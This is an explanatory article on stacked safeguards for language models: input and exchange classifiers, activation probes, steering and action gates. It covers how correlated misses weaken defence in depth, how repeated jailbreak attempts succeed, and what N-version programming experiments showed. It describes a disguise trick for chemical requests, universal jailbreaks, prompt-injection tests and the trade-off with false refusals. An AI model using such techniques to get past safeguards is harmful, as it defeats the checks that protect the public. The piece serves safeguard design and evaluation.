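# Layered safeguards for language models: correlated failures and combined costs

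## What are layered safeguards, and why do developers use them?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text in response to what users type. Some users ask for help that the developer does not want the model to give, such as how to grow a dangerous virus or break into a company's computers. Developers therefore build safeguards into the model and around it. A safeguard is a component that makes harmful output less likely, such as a training procedure or a filter on incoming requests. The leading developers use several safeguards at once. Each one is then called a layer, and the ordered set of layers for one model is called a stack.

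Developers stack safeguards because none is good enough alone, and they hope one layer will catch what another lets through. Attackers write jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer past a model's protections. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, concedes in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that no system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

Much of a safeguard stack is separate from the model, so a company can release one model with two different stacks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products, released in November 2026, that share the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and anyone can use it. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for Mythos. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card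 (the safety report that a developer publishes with a model), Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the whole difference between the two to Mythos's more permissive safeguards.

### One request on its way through a stack

A user who wants the procedure for making a dangerous chemical might tell the model to call every reagent a "food flavouring". Attackers used this trick to get past Anthropic's earlier filters during the company's own adversarial testing.

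The request first goes through an input classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that scores the user's text and blocks it if the score is too high. Because it processes only the user's side of the conversation, it can stop an attack before the model responds, but it has to predict whether the answer would be harmful. Some input classifiers are guard models, which are language models trained to classify requests or answers as harmful or harmless.

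A request that gets through reaches the model itself, which the developer has trained with examples and feedback to decline such requests. The model can use the whole conversation as context, including its own partly written answer, but the attacker interacts with it directly, so a well-disguised request can get it to comply.

Developers can also steer the model, which means changing its behaviour while it runs, without retraining. The simplest method is a safety prompt, a standing instruction added alongside the user's text. Other methods alter how the model chooses each next word, or alter its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe one such method, called representation engineering. Researchers show the model material about a concept such as honesty, find the corresponding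 direction in the activations, and then add or subtract that direction as the model answers. Steering influences every answer, or only those that another component has selected, but does not itself detect or block anything. The evidence for one deployed case is second-hand. According to jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki that summarises the system card of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic used changed prompts and steering to limit that model's help with building other frontier language models, on roughly 0.03% of traffic.

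A probe is a small classifier that can check a model's activations while the model writes. It learns which patterns of activation go with harmful exchanges, and it needs little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. Because it uses the model's internal state rather than the wording, it may still detect chemistry in a recipe that calls the chemicals "flavourings". Anthropic argues that internal states are much harder for attackers to manipulate than final outputs, and found in testing that its probe and its external classifier each caught things the other missed.

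An output classifier checks the text the user would receive and cuts it off if it looks harmful, but in this case the text is about flavourings and looks harmless. Anthropic therefore replaced its separate input and output classifiers with a single "exchange" classifier, which checks the answer alongside the request, and successful jailbreaks by human testers fell by more than half.

When a model works as an agent, running commands or spending money, the harm comes more from what it does than from what it writes. A gate can check each action before it runs, using fixed rules, a monitoring model or a person's approval. The gate has access to the exact command and its target, but not necessarily to the plan they belong to. Some gates depend on the model's own training. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a policy of asking users to confirm high-risk actions when the model operates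 a computer. OpenAI trained the model to follow that policy, so a model that departs from its training may also fail to ask. Two months later, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use of its next model with tools. This monitoring is separate from the model, but it does not necessarily stop an action.

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, sort defences into six stages that follow roughly the same route: training, input guard, input modification (which includes safety prompts), inference (which includes steering), output refinement and output guard. Output refinement, the only stage not described above, uses a second language model to inspect the finished answer and possibly rewrite it instead of blocking it. The study covers only single-prompt attacks, so it has no stage for an agent's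 actions.

### Misses, false refusals and the threshold

All these components make two kinds of mistakes. A miss is a harmful request or action that a safeguard lets through. A false refusal is a harmless request that a filter blocks or the model declines. A classifier typically produces a score, and the system blocks anything that scores above a threshold the developer chooses. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false refusals. The counts below are invented and show one classifier handling 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful.

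| Threshold | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, let through (misses) | Harmless, answered | Harmless, blocked (false refusals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (cautious) | 95 | 5 | 9,702 | 198 |
| High (lenient) | 80 | 20 | 9,880 | 20 |

Most of the requests that the cautious setting blocks are harmless, even though it misses only 5% of attacks and refuses only 2% of harmless requests. This is because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1. Out of 10,000 requests, it blocks 293, and 198 of those are harmless.

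Anthropic loosened a boundary of this sort in 2026. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June, it deliberately tuned the classifiers cautiously, and they fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Users who triggered one got an answer from an older, less capable Claude model, a milder penalty than a refusal. The initial setting blocked almost everything in biology. By August, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic had rewritten the rules the classifier learns from, retrained it, and cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Much of the reduction came from what Anthropic calls the safety margin, a band of requests that are very likely benign but that the classifier blocks anyway.

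Anthropic made that change partly by moving the threshold and partly by improving the classifier. Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a better classifier can reduce one without increasing the other. Anthropic did not report the number of misses alongside the 85% figure, saying only that the new classifier still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research (work that could serve good or bad ends). For Fable 5.1, in September, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because the model had become more capable there. It accepted that the classifiers would block some benign work, though still less often than at Fable 5's launch.

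Where the boundary should go also depends on what attackers can observe. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's apology for making some safeguards invisible to users. The company hid them because a hidden safeguard can be narrowly targeted and affect few harmless requests, whereas a visible one is easier to work around, so keeping it robust means more false positives.

Safety training has no threshold to set, but it can involve the same trade-off between unsafe answers and needless refusals. On OpenAI's biology tests, run without the model's filters, GPT-5.6 Sol gave unsafe answers to 5.7% of severe prompts, up from 4.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Needless refusals of benign prompts fell from 8.3% to 1.1%. Whether this was an overall improvement depends partly on how many of the extra unsafe answers the other layers block.

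### How weak layers could add up to a strong stack

The simplest way to combine layers is to let any one of them stop a request, as Luo and Han do with their guards. An attack on such a veto stack succeeds only if every layer misses it. The joint miss rate is the share of harmful requests that every layer misses.

Layered safeguards apply a principle that engineers call defence in depth, which means having several protections against the same failure so that the system stays safe even if some of them fail. A nuclear plant, for example, needs reliable normal operation, but also surveillance and an emergency plan in case normal operation fails. The best-known illustration of the principle is the psychologist James Reason's comparison of protections to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, which represent the conditions in which that protection fails, and an accident normally happens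 only when the holes in all the slices line up.

Dung and Mai give a numerical example in their work on methods for making highly capable AI systems safe. A single technique that fails one time in a hundred leaves a risk of 0.01. If ten techniques each fail one time in ten, their failures are independent, and harm requires all ten to fail at once, the risk is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. In general, for independent layers with miss rates m₁, m₂ and so on up to mₙ, the joint miss rate is m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ. With enough independent layers, a developer could therefore reach a low risk using mediocre safeguards instead of an excellent one.

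That calculation assumes the techniques fail independently. Dung and Mai point out that if all ten always fail together, the risk stays at 0.1 and the nine extra layers add no protection. The single technique, with a risk of 0.01, would then be the better choice.

Multiplying the layers' miss rates also assumes that any layer can block a request on its own, and parts of real stacks don't work this way. In a cascade, a layer that uses little compute sends only suspicious requests to one that uses more, which makes the decision, so an attack gets through if either layer misses it.

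OpenAI applies the same reasoning to the steps of an attack as to layers of safeguards. It says meaningful help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, each of which has to get past the safeguards. Even if poor safeguards let through nine in ten harmful requests, an attacker who needed 50 in a row to get through, with no retries, would succeed only about one time in 200. This calculation doesn't hold for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across many different requests, because after it has worked once it will probably work again. Both OpenAI and Anthropic direct much of their testing at finding such jailbreaks.

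### Layering as stated practice

Developers say openly that they use layered safeguards. Dung and Mai cite a 2025 paper in which Google DeepMind appeals to defence in depth against misuse, and a page on which OpenAI lists it among its core principles. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, also from 2025, describes expert testers whose job was to get past all of the company's defences end to end, as a determined adversary might.

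The GPT-5.6 card, from July 2026, describes OpenAI's safeguards for biology and cybersecurity in more detail. The first is safety training. Two of the three models in the family also have classifiers on their activations that pause the answer while a separate check decides whether to block it. A fast classifier checks every conversation for the two topics and passes what it flags to a reasoning model, which blocks high-risk responses. OpenAI also reviews suspicious accounts and bans them in the worst cases. It trained the model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards", so it evidently thinks independence has to be engineered.

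OpenAI also calls this stack "more than the sum of its parts", and outside testing gives that claim mixed support. SecureBio, an organisation that evaluates biological risks, reports in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that the model occasionally gave potentially hazardous information when the surrounding safeguards were off, for instance on the pandemic potential of viral mutations. The best models on SecureBio's test refuse over 90% of high-risk prompts, using model-level and system-level safeguards together. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of its work on GPT-5.6, often within hours. Its testers could see the classifiers' labels, which real attackers cannot. OpenAI began fixing the jailbreaks they reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

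The argument for layers leaves two questions open. The first is whether the layers fail independently, and OpenAI's figures give a reason to doubt that they do. Its monitor missed 12.3% of high-risk biology cases when scanning prompts and 10.3% when scanning answers. If the two scans failed independently, and a catch by either counted, both would miss about 1.3% of cases, but the overall miss rate was 5.2%. For cybersecurity, the same calculation gives about 5%, but the monitor missed 19.4%. OpenAI does not explain how it combined the scans, but the overall miss rate is lower than that of either scan alone, which is consistent with counting a catch by either. The second question is how much each layer burdens people who ask harmless questions, since a layer that can block an attack can also block a student's question about viruses, and every check takes time and computing power.

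## How much protection is lost when layers fail together?

OpenAI's biology monitor, which scans both prompts and answers, missed about four times as many high-risk cases as it would have if the two scans failed independently. This kind of dependence can be measured with phi (φ), the correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes, which here are whether each of two layers misses a given harmful request. Phi is 0 when the misses are uncorrelated and positive when the layers tend to miss the same requests. Phi and the two miss rates determine the share of attacks that get past both layers.

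### The joint miss rate of two layers

Suppose two layers check the same harmful request, which comes at random from a large collection. Let X₁ equal 1 if the first layer misses it and 0 if not, and define X₂ in the same way for the second layer. The average of X₁ is the first layer's miss rate, m₁, and the average of X₂ is m₂. The product X₁X₂ equals 1 only when both layers miss, so its average is the joint miss rate, J. The covariance of the two outcomes is J − m₁m₂, which is the joint miss rate minus what it would be under independence. Dividing a covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, and a yes-or-no outcome with average m has a standard deviation of √(m(1 − m)). Solving for J gives:

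J = m₁m₂ + φ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use this identity to analyse stacks of jailbreak defences. The first term is the familiar product for independent layers, and the second is the penalty for correlation. If each layer misses 10% of harmful requests, the square root comes to 0.09, so J = 0.01 + 0.09φ. For 1,000 harmful requests, that means:

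| Phi | Both miss | Only the first misses | Only the second misses | Both catch | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 90 | 810 | 1% |
| 0.4 | 46 | 54 | 54 | 846 | 4.6% |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 900 | 10% |

Each layer misses 100 requests in every row, so a developer who knew only the two miss rates could not tell these stacks apart. With a phi of 0.4, a stack lets through 4.6 times as many attacks as it would if its layers failed independently. Even a phi of 0.11 would double the joint miss rate.

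The relative loss is larger for better layers. Two layers that each miss 1% would jointly miss 0.01% if their failures were independent. At a phi of 0.4, they would miss about 0.41%, some 40 times as much.

Phi values near 0.4 occur in practice. OpenAI's biology figures imply a phi of about 0.39, if a catch by either scan counts as a catch by the monitor. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested language models as judges of the actions that AI agents propose. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions they should have blocked. Multiplying their miss rates predicts that 1.1% of these actions would get past both judges, but 5.2% did, which gives a phi of about 0.43.

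The identity is exact only for two layers that check the same input. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that deployed layers run in sequence, so a layer that rewrites or adds to the prompt changes what the next one checks.

Placing two layers at different points doesn't guarantee that phi is 0. Anthropic protects some of its agents with a probe on incoming data and a classifier on outgoing actions, and writes that an attack "would have to defeat both independently". An attack does have to get past both, but one that gets past the probe may be more likely than other attacks to get past the classifier, and in that case phi is positive.

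With three or more layers, the phi of each pair is not enough to calculate the joint miss rate. Suppose three layers each miss 100 requests in 1,000. All three miss the same 10 requests, and each also misses 90 that the other two catch. Any two layers then jointly miss 10 requests, as they would if they were independent, so phi is 0 for every pair. Yet 1% of requests get past all three layers, ten times the 0.1% obtained by multiplying their miss rates, because the third layer catches none of the requests that the first two both miss.

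### Why phi cannot always reach 1

The joint miss rate can't be higher than the smaller of the two miss rates, because a request that gets past both layers has to get past the better one. It also can't be lower than m₁ + m₂ − 1. If one layer missed 70% of requests and the other 60%, for instance, at least 30% would get past both. For any pair of reasonably good safeguards, m₁ + m₂ − 1 is negative, so the lower limit is 0, reached when each layer catches everything the other misses. For two layers that each miss 10%, this best case corresponds to a phi of about −0.11.

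The upper limit on J also sets an upper limit on phi. A phi of 1 would require both layers to miss exactly the same requests, which is impossible if one misses more than the other. Take a layer that misses 50 requests in 1,000 and another that misses 200. At least 150 requests get past the second layer and not the first, however much the two have in common. Setting J equal to the smaller miss rate, m₁, in the identity gives the formula that Yang uses for the maximum:

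φₘₐₓ = √(m₁(1 − m₂) / (m₂(1 − m₁)))

For two layers with miss rates of 5% and 20%, the maximum correlation between their misses is about 0.46. At that value, everything that gets past the better layer also gets past the weaker one, so the joint miss rate is 5%, compared with 1% under independence.

The same phi can therefore indicate different degrees of overlap for different pairs of layers. For two layers that each miss 10%, a phi of 0.4 puts the joint miss rate 40% of the way from independence to complete overlap. For layers that miss 5% and 20%, the same phi puts it 87% of the way there. Yang accounts for this by reporting both phi and phi divided by its maximum.

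### What a correlated second layer still adds

Correlation reduces the value of a second layer without necessarily removing it. Let q be the share of the first layer's misses that the second layer also misses. Adding the second layer then lowers the miss rate from m₁ to m₁q, so the gain is:

m₁ − J = m₁(1 − q)

As Alotaibi and Ahmed note, adding a second layer gives a positive gain whenever it blocks anything that the first admits. In the example with two layers that each miss 10% of attacks, an independent second layer catches 90% of what the first lets through, a gain of 9 percentage points. At a phi of 0.4, it catches 54%, a gain of 5.4 points, which may still be well worth having. But a developer who had counted on 9 points would greatly overestimate the stack's safety, because 4.6% of attacks would get through instead of the expected 1%.

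The gain from adding a layer also depends on which layer is already in place. Suppose one layer has a 5% miss rate, another has a 20% miss rate, and the weaker layer misses everything the better one misses. Adding the better layer to the weaker one cuts the miss rate from 20% to 5%, while adding the weaker layer to the better one gains nothing. Phi is about 0.46 either way, so a high phi is not by itself a reason to reject a new layer.

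A layer that performs worse on its own can still be the better addition. Suppose the existing layer misses 10%, and the developer can add either a layer that misses 5%, with a phi of 0.5, or an independent one that misses 20%. The first option gives a joint miss rate of about 3.8% and the second gives 2%. Dung and Mai similarly argue that AI safety researchers should often favour techniques whose failures are less correlated with those of other techniques, even over techniques that fail less often.

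The formula extends to longer stacks, where each new layer multiplies the combined miss rate by the share of remaining attacks that it misses. That share has to be measured on attacks that got past all the earlier layers, because a miss rate measured on harmful requests in general may be far too low.

### What happens when attackers try again

An attacker whose first attempt fails can usually make another. If every attempt has the same chance J of getting past all the layers, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − J)ᴺ. With 50 attempts, the attacker has a 40% chance of success if the joint miss rate J is 1%, and about a 90% chance if it is 4.6%. An even chance takes 69 attempts in the first case and 15 in the second. These figures assume that the attacker needs only one success. In OpenAI's calculation about cyberattacks, all 50 requests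 had to get through, so repetition worked against the attacker.

Real attempts are not independent, however, mainly because some requests are much harder to get through than others. In an extreme case, a joint miss rate of 4.6% could mean that 46 requests in 1,000 always get past the layers and the other 954 never do. Trying each request fifty times would then get no more requests through than trying each one once.

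In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found an intermediate pattern in data from an earlier jailbreaking experiment with 159 harmful prompts and several leading models. For each prompt, success rose with the number of attempts as the formula predicts. The average over all prompts generally rose much more slowly, because a few prompts had extremely low success rates. The exception was Meta's Llama 3 8B, on which every prompt eventually worked and the average rose faster.

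In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this pattern to make predictions. They give each request its own chance of success and assume that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Attempts are then independent only for a given request. After N attempts, the share of requests that have succeeded is approximately 1 − C × N^(−α), where C and α depend on the shape of the distribution. When α is small, many requests have almost no chance of success, so the share that has not succeeded falls slowly as N grows.

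The figures below are the shares of harmful requests that succeed at least once in 50 attempts. They come from applying this model to the two layers that each miss 10%, with α set to 0.4, a value Feng and colleagues use in a simulation.

| How the chance of success varies | Joint miss rate 1% | Joint miss rate 4.6% | Joint miss rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every request | 40% | 90% | 99.5% |
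| Varies between requests (α = 0.4) | 28% | 55% | 67% |
| Each request always or never succeeds | 1% | 4.6% | 10% |

For a given joint miss rate, a smaller share of requests eventually succeeds when requests vary in difficulty. But this variation is also one reason layers miss together, so it may have raised the joint miss rate.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and its safeguards show how far actual results can differ from an estimate that assumes independence. The tests covered prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that an agent reads while it works. An automated attacker from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. With probes checking the incoming material, 2.05% of attempts succeeded. The attacker succeeded at least once in 18 scenarios. It would have succeeded in about 39 if each attempt had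 independently had a 2.05% chance of success.

In the same tests, a layer's apparent value depended on whether one counted successful attempts or scenarios with at least one success. Without the probes, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, and these successes were spread across 31 scenarios. Adding the probes cut successful attempts by 78% but the number of such scenarios by only 42%. Against a stronger version of the attacker, the probes cut the share of successful attempts from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the number of scenarios with a success only from 38 to 36. The scenario count matters more if an attacker is patient enough to keep trying. Anthropic considers these tests harsher than real conditions because the attacker had trained on the same scenarios and because repeated attempts make detection more likely.

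The simple formula, which assumes that attempts are independent, is more accurate for fewer attempts. On a separate prompt injection benchmark, attacks on the earlier Claude Fable 5 succeeded 0.6% of the time with one attempt and 6.5% of the time with 15. The formula gives about 8.6% for 15 attempts.

Correcting for difficulty can also go too far. A tester might try each request 100 times and use the success rates to predict what 1,000 attempts would achieve. This treats any request that failed all 100 times as one that can never succeed. When Feng and colleagues tested this method, its predictions were off by 12 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for their own method. In one case it predicted that 77% of requests would succeed, but the true figure was 93%.

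They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Random changes to the letters of a prompt worked less often than a trained attack model on the first attempt, but more often by the fifteenth. A stack that looks strong against single attempts may therefore be weak against repeated, low-effort ones. An adaptive attacker, who learns from each failure, can do better still because the chance of success rises with each attempt.

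### Misses intersect and false refusals unite

In a veto stack, any layer can refuse a request. An attack succeeds only if every layer misses it, so the stack's misses are the intersection of the layers' misses. A harmless request is refused if any layer refuses it, so the stack's false refusals are the union of the layers' false refusals. If each layer's error rates are fixed, more overlap between the layers' misses raises the stack's miss rate, while more overlap between their false refusals lowers its false-refusal rate. For any number of layers, the stack's miss rate is at most the lowest single-layer miss rate, and its false-refusal rate is at least the highest single-layer false-refusal rate.

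Ideally, a developer wants layers that miss different attacks but refuse the same harmless requests. The developer has to measure these two correlations separately, the first on harmful requests and the second on harmless ones. The two aims may also conflict. According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, a layer that differs from the others refuses harmless requests that the others would have answered.

The rule reverses in a simple cascade, where the system blocks a request only if both layers flag it. A false refusal then requires both layers to be wrong, but an attack gets through if either layer misses it. If each layer misses 10% of attacks, the cascade misses 19% when the layers' misses are independent, 15.4% at a phi of 0.4 and 10% at a phi of 1, so correlation between the misses makes the cascade safer.

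## What did engineers learn from redundant systems whose parts failed together?

Running three copies of a program gives no protection against a design mistake, because all three copies contain it. N-version programming, which researchers at UCLA developed in the 1970s, therefore has separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification. All the versions run on every input, and the system uses the majority's answer. Advocates expected the versions to fail independently, so that the chance of several failing together would be the product of their small individual failure rates. AI developers similarly hope that different safeguards will miss different attacks.

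The closest engineering counterpart to a two-layer veto stack is a reactor protection system in which either of two programs can order a shutdown. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of the field, takes this arrangement as its basic case. It differs from a voting system, which fails when most of its versions fail, but both designs lose protection when versions fail on the same input.

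### Twenty-seven versions of one program

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write their own version of the same program, which read simulated radar echoes, checked 15 conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each version so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared its outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program. A version failed a test if it crashed or got any of its 241 outputs wrong.

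The individual versions were reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But more than one version failed on 1,255 of the million inputs, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed at once. If versions with these failure rates had failed independently, more than one would have failed on only about 127 inputs.

The published counts also show how much a second version would reduce failures if either version could prevent one, as in a veto stack. On average across all 351 possible pairs, both versions failed on the same input about 13 times per million inputs, while a single version failed about 700 times. Adding a second version therefore cut failures by a factor of 54, a large gain but far less than the factor of about 1,900 expected if the versions had failed independently.

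Some pairs of programs failed together much less often than others, and a less reliable program could make the better partner. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times. Version 25, from California, failed only 97 times, but 94 of those failures were on inputs that version 8 also failed on. Version 24, also from California, failed 260 times, but never on the same input as version 8.

Different programmers had made some of the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame either mistake on the specification. About half of the faults they found involved two or more versions.

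### The critics and the reply

The result mattered because engineers already relied on the technique. The Airbus A310 used two different programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish railways used two to control signals. Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped develop N-version programming at UCLA, criticised the experiment in several papers, as did some of his former students. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

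The critics argued that the students had worked casually and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their versions failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also doubted that more testing would have solved the problem. In a separate study, Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that caused correlated failures, possibly because testers overlook the same things as programmers.

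The UCLA group also cited its own six-version experiment, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical. Knight and Leveson objected that counting identical faults does not test independence, which depends on whether versions fail on the same input. In their own data, faults in seemingly unrelated parts of two programs could cause such shared failures. They added that the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ.

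Knight and Leveson acknowledged that using students was a limitation, but the UCLA experiments also used students. Knight and Leveson saw no obvious reason why programs written by professionals would fail together less often. One of their participants had more than ten years' professional experience, and that person's program failed on some of the same inputs as a program by a student with no professional experience.

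A NASA-led team later ran the same kind of test on 20 programs from four universities and, according to the reply, reached the same conclusion. The team was not entirely separate, because Knight co-wrote the resulting paper, Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues' *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991). But John Kelly, one of the critics, was also a co-author.

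Redundancy still helped on average. In Knight and Leveson's data, majority voting among three versions cut the average failure rate from 0.07% to 0.004%, and in the NASA data it cut the rate from 0.6% to 0.02%. But Littlewood and colleagues point out that these are averages, and that some of the three-version systems from 1986 were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

### Uneven difficulty is enough to cause joint failures

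Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that versions of a program can fail together even if the programmers have no influence on each other. Shared mistakes therefore do not necessarily mean that the programmers had something in common, such as their training.

Their model gives each input x a difficulty, θ(x), which is the share of all the programs people might write that would fail on it. If a developer picks two programs at random, the chance that both fail on a particular input is θ(x)². On that one input, the programs are independent. Averaging over all inputs gives:

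joint failure rate = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If failures were independent, the probability that both programs fail would be the square of the average. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. When one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

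The same reasoning applies to safeguards. Suppose 80% of harmful requests are easy to catch and each of two layers misses 2% of them, while the other 20% are hard and each layer misses 42% of those. Out of 1,000 requests, each layer misses 16 easy ones and 84 hard ones, or 10% overall. If the misses were independent, both layers would miss 1% of requests. But both miss 42% × 42% = 17.6% of the hard requests and almost none of the easy ones, which is 3.6% of all requests. Phi is about 0.28, although the layers have nothing in common except the requests they check. A positive phi therefore doesn't prove that two safeguards share a flaw.

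Eckhardt and Lee worked through a case in which the average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a developer would need five versions to get the failure rate of a majority-voting system below one in a billion. With the variation in input difficulty that they assumed, the developer would need 17.

### Methods that find different cases hard

Eckhardt and Lee drew all the versions from one pool, so the same inputs were hard for every version. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed for versions built by different methods, for example in different programming languages or with different testing procedures. Each method then has its own difficulty for each input, θA(x) for method A and θB(x) for method B:

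joint failure rate = (average of θA × average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance is negative when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The pair then fails together less often than two independent methods with the same failure rates would.

In the example above, both layers did worst on the same fifth of requests. Suppose instead that the second layer does worst on a different fifth, with no overlap, and still misses 42% of those requests and 2% of the rest. Each layer still misses 10% overall, but the joint miss rate falls from 3.6% to 0.36%, well below the 1% expected if the layers failed independently.

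Evidence that real systems achieve this is thin. A review by Littlewood and colleagues reports that Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation between difficulties from two sets of experimental data. The correlation was positive for the 1986 programs and negative in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which the review calls rather contrived. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) mentions a more encouraging experiment, in which a combination of different procedures for finding software faults did better than independence would predict.

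Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. But they expected two equally reliable methods to do better together than either method used twice, because the two are unlikely to have difficulty with exactly the same cases. A developer has to measure the size of the improvement.

### Common causes and the beta factor

Physical parts also fail together. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, explains such failures the same way as shared failures in programs: some operating conditions are harder than others on every component.

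Reliability engineers usually describe common-cause failures with a simpler quantity, the beta factor (β). Yang defines it as the conditional probability that a common cause takes out the other channels too. For identical layers that each miss a share m of cases, one can treat a share β of those misses as common to every layer and the rest as independent. With n layers, the joint miss rate is then approximately:

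βm + ((1 − β)m)ⁿ

If m is 10% and β is 0.1, the common cause accounts for 1% of all cases. Two layers together miss about 1.8%, and ten layers still miss about 1%. The table compares this with the example of uneven difficulty, in which the same fifth of requests is hard for both layers. A single layer misses 10% in every column.

| Number of layers | Independent | Uneven difficulty | Beta of 0.1 |
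|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.26% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 0.003% | 1.0% |

Uneven difficulty raises the miss rate more than the common cause does when there are two layers, but far less when there are ten. Under the common cause, adding layers never gets the miss rate below 1%, while under uneven difficulty every extra layer still catches 58% of the hard requests that reach it. Engineers therefore cannot tell from a test of two layers how much a tenth would add. Dung and Mai compare ten techniques that each fail one time in ten with a single technique. At this beta, the ten would leave a risk of about one in a hundred, which is no better than the single technique.

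The two models are closely related. A beta of 0.1 here means that 1% of cases defeat every layer, and each layer independently misses about 9% of the other 99%. A jailbreak that worked against every safeguard would produce cases that defeat every layer.

According to Knight and Leveson, hardware designers look systematically for common causes of failure and change the design to remove them or make them less likely. Littlewood and Strigini describe several ways to do this. One is separation, such as using separate power supplies or teams that don't communicate, which keeps any one cause from reaching more than one part. At best, separation makes failures independent. Developers can also force the parts to differ, for example by requiring different algorithms, or choose parts with known and complementary strengths, such as hardware that is most reliable in different temperature ranges. For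 defence in depth, Littlewood and Strigini recommend making each layer especially strong against the threats most likely to get past the others.

Aircraft makers have disagreed about whether to use diverse software. Airbus used it in the A320, A330 and A340. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the versions separate would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which helps to catch errors in the requirements. Both companies used more than one type of processor in their redundant computers.

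If nobody can assume independence, the combined system needs its own test, and stricter reliability targets require longer tests. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a protection system must handle about 46,000 demands without a failure to give 99% confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Engineers completed such a test for the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. A target of one failure in a million demands would require 4.6 million demands without a failure. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

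### The experiment repeated with AI programmers

Coding agents have made it easy to produce many versions of a program. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with 23 language models using five coding tools. Each combination wrote the interceptor program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the screening. On a million random inputs, two or more of these 48 failed together 429 times, when about 115 such failures would be expected if the programs failed independently.

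That is 3.7 times the prediction, whereas the students' programs failed together ten times as often as predicted. The lower ratio doesn't mean the AI-written programs were more diverse, because majority voting helped them less. Voting among three of them cut the average number of failures by a factor of three, from 387 to 131, while voting among the students' programs cut it by a factor of more than ten. Voting would help this little only if many programs failed at once. The published averages imply that a shared failure involved at least a dozen of the 48 AI-written programs on average, compared with about three of the students' 27 in 1986.

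The failures came from a few kinds of bug that recurred across languages and coding tools. Ron and colleagues trace most of them to particularly hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. About two-thirds of the possible groups of three versions never failed under majority voting, so here too the result depended heavily on which versions were combined.

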